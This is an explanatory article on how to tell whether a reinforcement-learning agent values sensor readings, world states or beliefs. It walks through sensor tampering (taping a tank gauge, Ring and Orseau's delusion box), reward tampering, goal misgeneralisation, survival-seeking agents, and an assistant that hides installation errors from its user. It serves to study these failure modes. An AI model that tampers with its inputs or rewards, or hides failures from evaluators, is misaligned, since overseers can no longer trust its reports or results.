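# Observation-based and world-state reward hypotheses for agents in partially observable environments

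## Agents that see only part of the world

The observation-based and world-state reward hypotheses are rival descriptions of what a trained agent pursues when its sensors show it only part of its world. Under the observation-based hypothesis, the agent values certain sensor readings. Under the world-state hypothesis, it values certain facts about the world and uses the readings as evidence of them. A third possibility is that the agent values its own beliefs. In ordinary conditions, all three kinds of agent may behave identically, so they can be hard to tell apart.

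Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple example in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016). A teacher tries to teach an AI system what a strawberry is by holding objects up to a webcam and labeling them as strawberries or not. The system receives only pixels, so the concepts "the thing causing this image is a strawberry" and "this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry" fit the labels equally well. If the system learned the pixel concept and was then given a goal involving strawberries, it could meet that goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam.

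*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) gives a longer version, in which one person puts objects on a pedestal and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm through the strawberry and the second person's judgement to the button press, and the system could learn a concept based on any link. If it learned "whatever makes that person see a strawberry", a good plastic strawberry would qualify. If it learned "whatever gets the button pressed", a little robot that ran over and pressed the button would qualify. Yudkowsky argues that concepts near the button end will fit the labels best, since they also cover the mistakes. If the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no fact about strawberries explains the label. The argument assumes a learner that understands the whole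 chain and chooses concepts only for predictive accuracy. A learner with a strong enough preference for simple concepts might learn "strawberry" and treat the scarf as noise, and Yudkowsky allows that something along these lines could work.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard mathematical model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but many corridors look alike, and it sometimes moves too far or mistakes a corridor for a corner.

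The model has a handful of parts. A *state*, s, is a description of the world complete enough that knowing the past as well would not help anyone predict what happens next. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *reward* is a number attached to what happens, and the agent's task is to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. If the agent could see the state, that would be everything. In a POMDP it gets an *observation*, o, instead, and the *observation function*, O(o|s), gives the probability of each observation in each state. (Kaelbling and colleagues also let the observation depend on the action just taken. The shorter notation can absorb this by making that action part of the state.)

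A policy that responds only to the latest observation would have the robot do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. The robot does better to remember, and a compact way of remembering is a *belief*: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief makes the rest of the history redundant, since no further detail about the past would improve the agent's guess about the present or its expected reward. After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

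b′(s′) = O(o|s′) × Σₛ P(s′|s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o|a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O(o|s′) gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A water tank is full or empty with probability 0.5 each. Its gauge reads "full" with probability 0.9 if the tank is full and 0.1 if it is empty, and readings are independent given the tank's state. The agent waits, which doesn't change the water level, and the gauge reads "full". The full state gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the empty state 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing 0.45 by the total, 0.50, gives a belief of 0.9 that the tank is full. A second "full" reading would raise that belief to about 0.99, while an "empty" reading would return it to 0.5.

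An agent's beliefs also change when it sees nothing notable. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, one of them a visible goal. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three. It steps east, a move that succeeds nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probability that it is on the westernmost square therefore falls from a third to a tenth.

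In this model the reward depends on the state of the world and the action. This was so in 1998 and remains so in *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (2026), which uses the same belief update. This textbook convention is sensible for a designer who knows the task, but it is not evidence about what an agent ends up pursuing after training.

### The training reward and the learned goal

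In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy until it collects a lot of that reward. The resulting policy may pursue the training reward, or it may pursue something that happened to go along with that reward during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a well-known example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong thing.

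*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the point formally. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two rewards if both make the same policies optimal in every condition that occurs during training. The paper proves that if two such rewards differ greatly in some conditions outside training, and the training procedure could return any agent that performs optimally in training, then the procedure could return an agent that competently pursues the wrong reward in those conditions. The strawberry lessons are ambiguous in this sense as long as the teacher holds up only real objects. A teacher who also held up photographs and labelled them "no" would remove some of the ambiguity, though a good enough fake would bring it back.

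The theorem shows what may happen but not how likely it is, and real training procedures favour some high-scoring agents over others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals emerge in practice. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and counted which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The agents had not been trained to choose between objects. Yet a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The preferences depended more on shape than on colour, and preferences for features of the first goal often persisted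 after training on the second.

So the agents had something like stable goals, and nobody could have inferred those goals from the last reward function. The experiment does not answer the strawberry question, however, because every cross in the images the agents saw was also a cross in the maze. An agent seeking crosses and an agent seeking pictures of crosses would have produced the same data.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

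If the training reward does not determine an agent's goal, researchers have to infer the goal from other evidence, and the obvious place to start is the agent's behavior. Two families of methods infer goals from behavior.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Stuart Russell's 1998 formulation, repeated in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), infers the reward from three things: the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, the sensory inputs it received, and a model of the environment. Behaviour rarely picks out one reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always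 has more than one member, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, in which an agent keeps returning to one state, from which chance sometimes carries it to two others. The agent may value the state it returns to, but it could just as well value either of the other two. A reward function is *identifiable* if the available behaviour singles it out, up to changes that never affect a choice, such as doubling every reward. When the reward is not identifiable, the sensible output is a probability distribution over rewards, which Ramachandran and Amir compute.

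*Bayesian inverse planning* comes from cognitive science, where Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people guess what someone else is up to. The observer begins with a list of candidate goals, works out how an agent with each goal would plan, and asks how well each plan predicts the actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

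The last term is the probability of each goal before the observer sees any actions, and the sign ∝ means that the observer scales the results to add up to 1. If two goals are equally likely at first and the observed actions are three times as probable under one of them, that goal then has a probability of 0.75.

To get P(actions | goal), the observer needs an assumption about how well agents plan. Nearly everyone assumes that the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(β Q(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a, given the goal, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. With β = 5, an action that is better by 0.2 is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and with β = 20 it is about 55 times as likely. Mistakes are therefore possible under any goal, but an action that would lose a lot of reward under a goal is strong evidence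 against that goal. Ramachandran and Amir use the same rule, and Brown and Young's scores follow its two-option version.

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch animated agents move through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and paused the film partway to ask which goal was likely. Sometimes the wall in the middle had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. If the agent walked around the wall instead, people rated B less likely well before the agent reached its goal. The model also rated B less likely, closely matching people's judgements, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap.

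Those agents could see the whole maze. When an agent sees only part of its environment, its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. If it leaves an empty tank alone, it may not care about the water, or a misleading gauge may have made it believe the tank is full. The observer then has to infer the goal and the belief together. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. At each step, they multiply the probability of the action given a goal and a belief by the probability that the agent would have come to hold that belief.

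Either method can only rank the candidates on its list, called its *hypothesis space*. People usually write that list by hand, as *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes of inverse planning. This is a serious limitation for the strawberry question. Ramachandran and Amir make rewards functions of the state alone to avoid overfitting. For Baker and colleagues, the most basic kind of goal is to bring about a particular state of the environment. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) argues explicitly for using hidden states rather than raw observations to infer what an agent cares about. These choices are reasonable for the problems at hand, but an observer whose list holds only goals about the world will conclude that the agent has a goal about the world, even if the agent is holding a photograph up to its webcam.

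### Three hypotheses and a tank

The hypotheses should cover at least three kinds of reward. An *observation-based reward*, r(o), depends only on what the sensors show. A *world-state reward*, R(s), depends on the task-relevant facts of the world, whether or not the agent observes them. A *belief-dependent reward*, ρ(b), depends on the probabilities the agent assigns. An agent is observation-valuing, state-valuing or belief-valuing if a reward of that kind best describes its choices, even if it has no explicit representation of a goal. R(s) is limited to task-relevant facts because the state of the world includes the state of the sensors, so without that limit a reward for sensor readings could count as a world-state reward.

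The water tank illustrates the contrast. Its state consists of the water level and whether tape covers the gauge. The agent chooses one of three actions based on the readings so far, and then the gauge gives a final reading.

| Action | Cost | Water | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | Stays as it was | "Full" with probability 0.9 if the tank is full, 0.1 if empty |
| Fill the tank | 0.3 | Full | "Full" with probability 0.9 |
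| Tape the gauge | 0.1 | Stays as it was | Always "full" |

Taping the gauge is *sensor tampering*, which means changing how the reading depends on the world instead of changing the world. Once the tape is on, the gauge reads "full" whether or not there is water in the tank. The reading therefore doesn't change the belief of an agent that knows about the tape.

A state-valuing agent gets a reward of 1 if the tank ends up full, and an observation-valuing agent gets 1 if the final reading is "full". Each gets 0 otherwise, and each also incurs penalties for its actions. A belief-valuing agent's reward depends on its final belief. It could, for example, get the probability it assigns to the tank being full, or a reward for being sure either way.

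## Three kinds of reward function and how they are related

Two different reward functions are equivalent if every policy earns the same expected total reward under both. In that case, no behaviour could reveal which of the two an agent has.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use an observation-based reward, r(o), to study how much experience an agent needs to learn a POMDP. At each step the agent sees a reading, collects r(o) and then acts. They chose this reward because one tied to the hidden state could leak information about that state. For example, an agent that received a reward of 1 whenever the tank was full, and saw that reward, would always know whether the tank was full. An agent with a world-state reward, R(s), may never learn what reward it received. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension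 with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced POMDPs with belief-dependent rewards, ρ(b), for tasks whose goal is to gain information.

A *history-based reward* depends on everything the agent has observed and done, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ. This broader class includes the other three. Penalties for actions can be added to any of the four, so the derivations leave them out.

### From readings to states

Suppose the agent cannot change how the readings depend on the state, so that O(o|s) stays fixed. Then every observation-based reward has an equivalent world-state reward:

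R(s) = Σₒ O(o|s) r(o)

This is the average reward from the readings in state s. The agent's policy affects how likely each state is, but given the state, O alone determines how likely each reading is. Replacing r(o) by its average in each state therefore leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged. The conversion is mathematically simple, and Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) call it trivial in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*.

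In the tank example without tape, an agent that gets 1 for a "full" reading gets 0.9 on average when the tank is full and 0.1 when it is empty. Its expected reward is therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × [full], where [full] is 1 if the tank is full and 0 otherwise. The agent gets the 0.1 whatever it does, so its incentive is the same as if it got 0.8 for a full tank and nothing for an empty one.

The reduced strength matters only when filling carries a penalty. Let p be the agent's belief that the tank is full. Filling raises the probability of a full tank by 1 − p, so with a penalty of 0.3 the state-valuing agent fills if p is below 0.7. The observation-valuing agent gains only 0.8 × (1 − p) and fills if p is below 0.625. Starting from 0.5, readings from this gauge move the belief to 0.1, 0.9, 0.99 and so on, but never to a value between 0.625 and 0.7, so the two agents act alike after any run of readings.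 With a penalty of 0.45, they would act differently before the first reading, since the state-valuing agent would gain 0.5 by filling and the observation-valuing agent 0.4. But even then an observer could not conclude that one of them valued the gauge, because an agent that got 1.25 for a "full" reading would act like the state-valuing agent whatever the penalty, and an observer would predict the same behavior from both.

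Converting R(s) back to r(o) means finding a reward for each reading such that the rewards average to R(s) in every state. That gives one equation per state and one unknown per reading. For the tank, the solution is 1.125 for "full" and −0.125 for "empty", which average exactly 1 when the tank is full and 0 when it is empty. The conversion fails when there are too few readings or they are too much alike. If the tank had a third state, half full, in which the gauge read "full" half the time, any r(o) would give that state an average reward exactly midway between those for full and empty. A world-state reward can be higher for the half-full tank than for both others, and no r(o) can reproduce that.

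Liu and colleagues prove that agents can learn efficiently in POMDPs that rule out such cases. In its one-step form, their condition requires different beliefs about the state to predict noticeably different readings. This condition also guarantees that every R(s) has an equivalent r(o), although the values of r(o) may be extreme. If the gauge were right only 51% of the time, the reward would have to be 25.5 for a "full" reading and −24.5 for an "empty" one.

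### From states to beliefs and histories

A second averaging step, this time over the states the agent considers possible, turns a world-state reward into a belief-dependent one:

ρ(b) = Σₛ b(s) R(s)

For the state-valuing tank agent this is b(full), the probability it assigns to a full tank. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent appears to earn its reward just by believing that things are going well. They reply that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so when the agent's belief is 0.9, the tank is full nine times in ten, and the average reward is the same as if it depended on the tank's actual state. This argument fails if the model is wrong. If somebody had taped the gauge without the agent's knowledge, a "full" reading would raise its belief to 0.9 while the true probability stayed at 0.5.

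Engineers rely on a version of this conversion when they cannot measure what they care about. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that has to bring a system to rest with little effort. The reward depends on the system's full state, but in practice only partial measurements are available. Rewards computed from the true state made training unstable wherever the controller's estimate of the state was off, so the researchers computed the reward from the estimate too. (Theirs is a single estimated state, not a full probability distribution.)

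The formula for ρ(b) is linear, meaning that the reward at a mixture of two beliefs is the same mixture of their rewards. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) notes that a reward on the hidden state is necessarily linear in the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) uses the same property to distinguish ordinary POMDPs from the wider class. Nonlinear rewards, such as a reward for certainty, have no world-state equivalent. Suppose an agent gets 1 for being sure that the tank is full or sure that it is empty, and 0 for a belief of 0.5. A matching R(s) would have to give 1 in both states, so it would also give 1 at a belief of 0.5.

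Araya-López and colleagues give a more natural case, in which an agent searching for a hidden object can work out where it is without seeing it, by visiting every other place. The object is in the same spot before and after the agent works this out, so a reward function that depends only on the current state and action cannot reward the discovery. The state could include the agent's whole history, but the number of states would then become enormous.

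A simpler repair is to add an action. If the agent can guess the state and gets 1 for a correct guess, its best expected reward is the larger of b(full) and b(empty), so a world-state reward ends up rewarding certainty. Thomas and colleagues report that an existing framework along these lines is provably equivalent to belief rewards that are piecewise-linear and convex. It cannot express others, such as a reward for keeping an adversary uncertain. Whether a belief reward has a world-state equivalent therefore depends on which states and actions are allowed. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) states more generally that some decision problems defined on beliefs do not yield an optimal policy for any POMDP.

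The step from beliefs to histories is easier. Any function of the belief is also a function of the history, because an agent computes its belief from its starting belief and its history. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point by noting that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, combines the last two conversions. The agent infers a model of its environment, and the value of a history is the average value of the hidden events that are possible under the model given that history. Hibbard gives the example of judging that some dogs are reasonably happy while they are out of sight, apparently resting in the kitchen. The judgement comes from a mental model of the dogs, which was itself built using observations.

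Nothing in this chain requires the agent to observe what it values. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who donates to a malaria charity but may never see the results. Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value given the history does not change any policy's expected total reward, but it does not make the reward learnable either. If two states have different rewards but always produce the same observations, and the agent does not know which action leads to the better state, it cannot find out from experience. The post therefore proposes assigning rewards only to states that differ in some observable consequence. Rewards that depend on malaria patients satisfy this condition even if Alice never meets a patient.

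Histories can also distinguish cases that beliefs cannot. A "full" reading followed by an "empty" one leaves the tank agent's belief at 0.5, and so does the reverse order. A history-based reward function could reward only one of these orders, while a belief-dependent one must assign both the same value.

This extra freedom makes the history-based class nearly useless as a hypothesis about an agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that a history-based reward can be given only if the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy at every step. In their running example, a small grid where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, such a reward could be given for taking one step up, then going right, then stopping. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* raises the same objection to rewards that may depend on the observed history as well as the state, since any given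 policy is optimal for some reward of this kind. An observer who allowed every history-based reward could therefore explain anything the agent did. The narrower kinds are worth testing because each of them excludes some behaviour.

### When the agent can reach the sensor

The tank agent can also tape the gauge, which breaks the assumption behind the first conversion. Before any reading, with the tank equally likely to be full or empty, the three actions have these expected values:

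| Action | State-valuing agent | Observation-valuing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fill the tank | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Tape the gauge | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

Without tape, both agents fill the tank. When tape is available, the state-valuing agent still fills the tank, but the observation-valuing agent tapes the gauge. An agent that values b(full) has the same values as the state-valuing agent, because its beliefs take the tape into account. The observation-valuing agent prefers taping to filling at any price of tape below 0.4, while the state-valuing agent would not use tape even if it were free. The observation-valuing agent would tape the gauge even after a "full" reading, when waiting is worth 0.82 to it, because the working gauge can still err and the taped gauge always reads "full".

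However, an agent that tapes the gauge may still care about the water. If an agent gives weight w to the final reading and 1 − w to the water, filling the tank is worth 0.7 − 0.1w to it and taping the gauge is worth 0.4 + 0.5w, so it prefers taping only when w is above one half. It may therefore tape the gauge even if it gives the water almost half the weight, or fill the tank even if it gives the reading almost half.

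The same reward can thus lead to quite different behavior depending on the agent's options, so the reward function alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* gives the example of a reward for the number of blue pixels an agent's camera picks up. An agent that can earn this reward only by looking at blue objects will look at them, but one that can show itself solid blue images forever will do that instead.

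Mathematically, the repair is simple. The condition of the gauge is also a fact about the world, so it can go into the state. There are then four states, and the observation function, which now covers the taped gauge as well, is fixed again. The original formula applies, and it gives the reward for a "full" reading these equivalents:

| State | Equivalent world-state reward |
|---|---|
| Full tank, working gauge | 0.9 |
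| Empty tank, working gauge | 0.1 |
| Full tank, taped gauge | 1 |
| Empty tank, taped gauge | 1 |

So the observation-valuing agent also has a world-state reward, under which a taped gauge is the best outcome and the water stops mattering once the tape is on. Under both hypotheses, the agent cares about features of the world, but the hypotheses differ on which ones. This is why world-state rewards are restricted to task-relevant facts, since the two hypotheses would otherwise be the same.

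Everitt and colleagues build the same restriction into their causal model of tampering, where the relationship between the task-relevant features and the observation is a variable that the agent may influence. They explain that the full state can't replace the task-relevant features, because tampering need not change how the observation depends on the full state. If the agent holds a picture up to a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. What changes is the relationship between the camera's reading and the strawberry, the diamond, or the water.

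An agent that turns its head also changes how its observations relate to the things around it, but this is harmless. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes that relationship outside its intended range. People have to decide what that range is, because the mathematics does not supply it. They also have to decide that the water is the task-relevant fact about the tank. Someone who had bought the tank to test gauges might reasonably choose the gauge reading instead.

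### Whose observations count

So far, the agent and its reward have both depended on one gauge, but in real systems they may depend on different sensors. Everitt and colleagues give the agent and the reward function separate observations of the state, although they then assume for simplicity that the two observations are the same. Under that assumption, an agent that corrupts the shared sensor also loses the information it needs to act well, which gives it some reason to leave the sensor alone. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own sensor. For example, a tank agent with a window onto the water could tape the gauge and still know the water level perfectly.

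The window also makes the phrase "observation-valuing" ambiguous. An agent that valued its own observations might stick a picture of a full tank to the window, while one that valued the reward function's input would tape the gauge. Strictly, only the first agent has an observation-based reward, since r(o) refers to what the agent itself sees. For an agent that never sees the gauge, the reading is a hidden fact about a distant object, like the malaria patients. The distinction is less clear if the agent receives its reward as a number during training, which *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* describes as the usual assumption even where the state is hidden. That number is then another observation the agent could come to value.

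A person or program that scores the agent may observe the world differently from the agent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models this with separate observation functions for the human and the AI assistant, and a reward defined on the state of the world. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the extreme case, in which the agent sees the whole state and the human evaluator sees only part of it. In their example, an assistant installing software by typing commands can send error messages to a place where the user will not see them. A user who sees no errors cannot tell whether the assistant hid the errors from a failed installation or never attempted one, and so has to guess when scoring the result.

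Lang and colleagues model the guess as a belief about what happened, which the evaluator forms from the observations. The evaluator then scores the agent by the expected value of what happened under that belief. In the tank example, suppose the evaluator cares only about the water, sees only the gauge, and knows nothing about the agent's action. After a "full" reading, the evaluator believes that the tank is full with probability 0.9 and awards 0.9. After an "empty" reading, it awards 0.1. For an agent that values the award, waiting is worth 0.5, filling is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.52, and taping is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

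The evaluator's own reward here depends only on the world state, but the score it gives depends only on the gauge reading. The expected score in state s is again Σ O(o|s) r(o), where r(o) is now the evaluator's award for reading o. If the agent sees the same gauge, it in effect receives an observation-based reward, even though the evaluator doesn't care about the gauge itself.

The problem arises from what the evaluator doesn't know about the agent. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, which removes the gap between the score and the true value. This evaluator would see "full" on a taped gauge, know about the tape, and award 0.5. Taping would then be worth 0.4 and filling 0.7, as for the state-valuing agent. This case is unrealistic, as Lang and colleagues say, because an evaluator who knew that much could score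 the agent without looking at the gauge.

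## Arguments about ideal agents that can alter their own inputs

The tank agent chooses among three actions and knows what each one does. A more capable agent would have far more ways to interfere with its own sensors and would have to discover them. Several theorists have worked out what a perfectly rational agent would do in that position. Nobody could build most of these agents, but their behaviour follows from their definitions, so theorists can determine which goals lead to tampering, and when.

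### The delusion box

The starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), generalise AIXI to other goals and then give the agent a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets it rewrite its observations before they arrive. If the environment sends oᵉ, the agent receives

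o = d(oᵉ)

where d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d changes nothing. Taping the gauge amounts to choosing a d that returns "full" for every input. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number that arrives with each observation | Yes |
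| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learner can set the box to deliver the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It may doubt that the box exists, though. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because the agent gets 1 per step if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

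P > P r̄ + (1 − P)

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 2/3. For one that averages 0.9, it is about 0.91, since an agent that already does well has less to gain. The bound is loose, because an agent that expects to average 0.5 whether or not there is a box gains from trying it as soon as P passes 0.5, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires. An agent that has never encountered the box, or anything like it, is not that confident.

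In the tank example, suppose the observation-valuing agent assigns a probability q to the tape working, and that the gauge stays as it was if the tape fails. Taping is then worth 0.4 + 0.5q and filling the tank is worth 0.6, so the agent tapes the gauge if q is greater than 0.4. The state-valuing agent fills the tank whatever q is.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeker's goal on its observations alone, not on the state of the world, so the agent can satisfy the goal by using the box to produce the right string of observations. The agent's utility halves with every step of delay. If the agent assigns the box probability P and the shortest satisfying string has n observations, using the box is worth more than P × 2⁻ⁿ. If honest work takes k steps, it is worth less than 2⁻ᵏ. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For example, if three fake observations are enough and honest work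 takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/128, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the box is very unlikely. If honest work is as quick as faking, the threshold is 1, and the argument no longer shows that the agent will use the box.

The prediction-seeker uses the box to give itself inputs that it can predict perfectly. It learns its environment by making mistakes, and an environment with a low prior probability takes many mistakes to learn. The environments that contain a box have a higher combined prior probability than the particular one the agent lives in, so the agent becomes convinced that there is a box, and can start using it, before it has learned to predict everything else.

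The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from reading a sequence it wrote itself, because the box's output can never help it tell one environment with a box from another. It therefore returns to its real observations. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They support all these results with arguments, not full proofs. The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both care about how their expectations relate to what they see, but they want opposite things from their sensors, so an agent that values something about its own knowledge may or may not tamper with its inputs.

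The reinforcement learner can use the box to overwrite only its reward and let everything else through, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace the observations themselves. This difference matters once the agent can die, which becomes possible when Ring and Orseau place the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can change it. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to deliver nothing. The reinforcement learner gets full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so its best policy is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeker needs real information to stay alive, but using the box takes that information away. It might first find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. An observer would see it deal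 competently with the world for a long time, and could easily conclude that it cared about the world.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau within a year. He argued that their agents tamper with their inputs because the agents' utility comes from observations, and that an agent whose utility comes from a learned model of its environment need not tamper. He worked out two small examples.

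In the first example, the world has three hidden on-off variables, and the agent's observations show two of them but never the third. The agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if it sets one of its own switches to match the unseen variable. The variables usually run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, so the agent can infer the unseen one from the other two. But at every step there is a 1% chance that a variable takes the wrong value, which may make the agent's inference wrong, so it has to keep observing. The agent can also overwrite both of its observations. It doesn't, because its estimate of the unseen variable would then drift towards chance accuracy and its average utility towards 0.5.

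In the second example, the variable the agent cares about appears directly in its observation. This is closer to the tank, because an observation-valuing agent and a state-valuing agent would look at the same thing. The agent earns 1 for correctly predicting the variable's next value, which changes at random at most once every four steps. With its sensor working, the agent is certain of three predictions in four and guesses the other, averaging 0.875. With its sensor overwritten, it averages 0.5, because it can set the observation to any value but this does not change the variable.

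Both results depend on the agent's record of its own actions. Its model includes the fact that overwriting a sensor makes the sensor uninformative, so the agent can foresee that it would be guessing. Hibbard points out that if utility could not depend on actions, the agent could not take its own blindness into account. He compares the situation to watching a film. The film fills his eyes and ears with false information, but because he knows it is a film, it changes his picture of a made-up world and not of the real one.

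Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard proposes writing a description that something in the learned model will match. In his first example, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" fits exactly one variable. In a real system, the description might be a person's name and photographs, together with some specification of health. If nothing in the model fits, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions.

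This moves the strawberry problem without solving it. A good model of Yudkowsky's classroom contains the strawberry, the image of the strawberry and the labeller's judgement that it is a strawberry. A description made of labelled pictures may match any of the three, and an agent that defined its utility over the image would have a model-based utility function and still hold a photograph up to the webcam. Hibbard's examples avoid this because each has only three variables and a description that fits only one of them.

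Two other conditions are easier to meet. The agent must learn a roughly correct model, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a separate utility function that rewards learning. The world must also be partly random, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model has nothing left to learn from its sensors and loses its reason to keep them accurate (though it gains no reason to fake them). Hibbard says he has shown his point by example and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. He does prove the related result that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement will not replace its utility function, provided nothing in the environment can read or rewrite its program.

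### A causal model of tampering

Ring and Orseau's box can do anything to an observation. The causal model of Everitt and colleagues, in which the link between the task-relevant features and the observation is itself a variable, also shows where the incentive to tamper comes from. They write the observation as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ stands for those features at time t and Θₜ for the link. In the tank example Sₜ is the water and Θₜ is either "working" or "taped". The agent's action A₁ can raise the next reward R₂ by two routes:

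A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ (fill the tank)

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂ (tape the gauge)

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase the reward it observes. Diagrams of this kind can only rule out such a goal, which they do when no route runs through Θ. When there is a route, the agent may or may not have the goal, depending on the numbers. The observation-valuing tank agent has such a route, but it would fill the tank if tape were expensive enough.

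In another version of the diamond-pushing grid, the agent can tamper with its own view. It sees only four tiles, up and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view of one of the four tiles, and the fakes move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

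One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues examine is a history-based reward, which can be designed to reward the agent only while it follows one particular policy. It can therefore prevent tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write such a reward could more easily write the policy. Designers want to reward completion of the task and leave the method to the agent, but a history-based reward that does this is hard to write when the agent can influence what its observations mean.

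The other remedy, which takes up Hibbard's idea, is for designers to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs. The reward is calculated from the agent's estimate of where the diamonds are, not from the camera image, so the agent gets no reward for diamonds it knows are fake. Observations still matter because the agent uses them to update its estimate.

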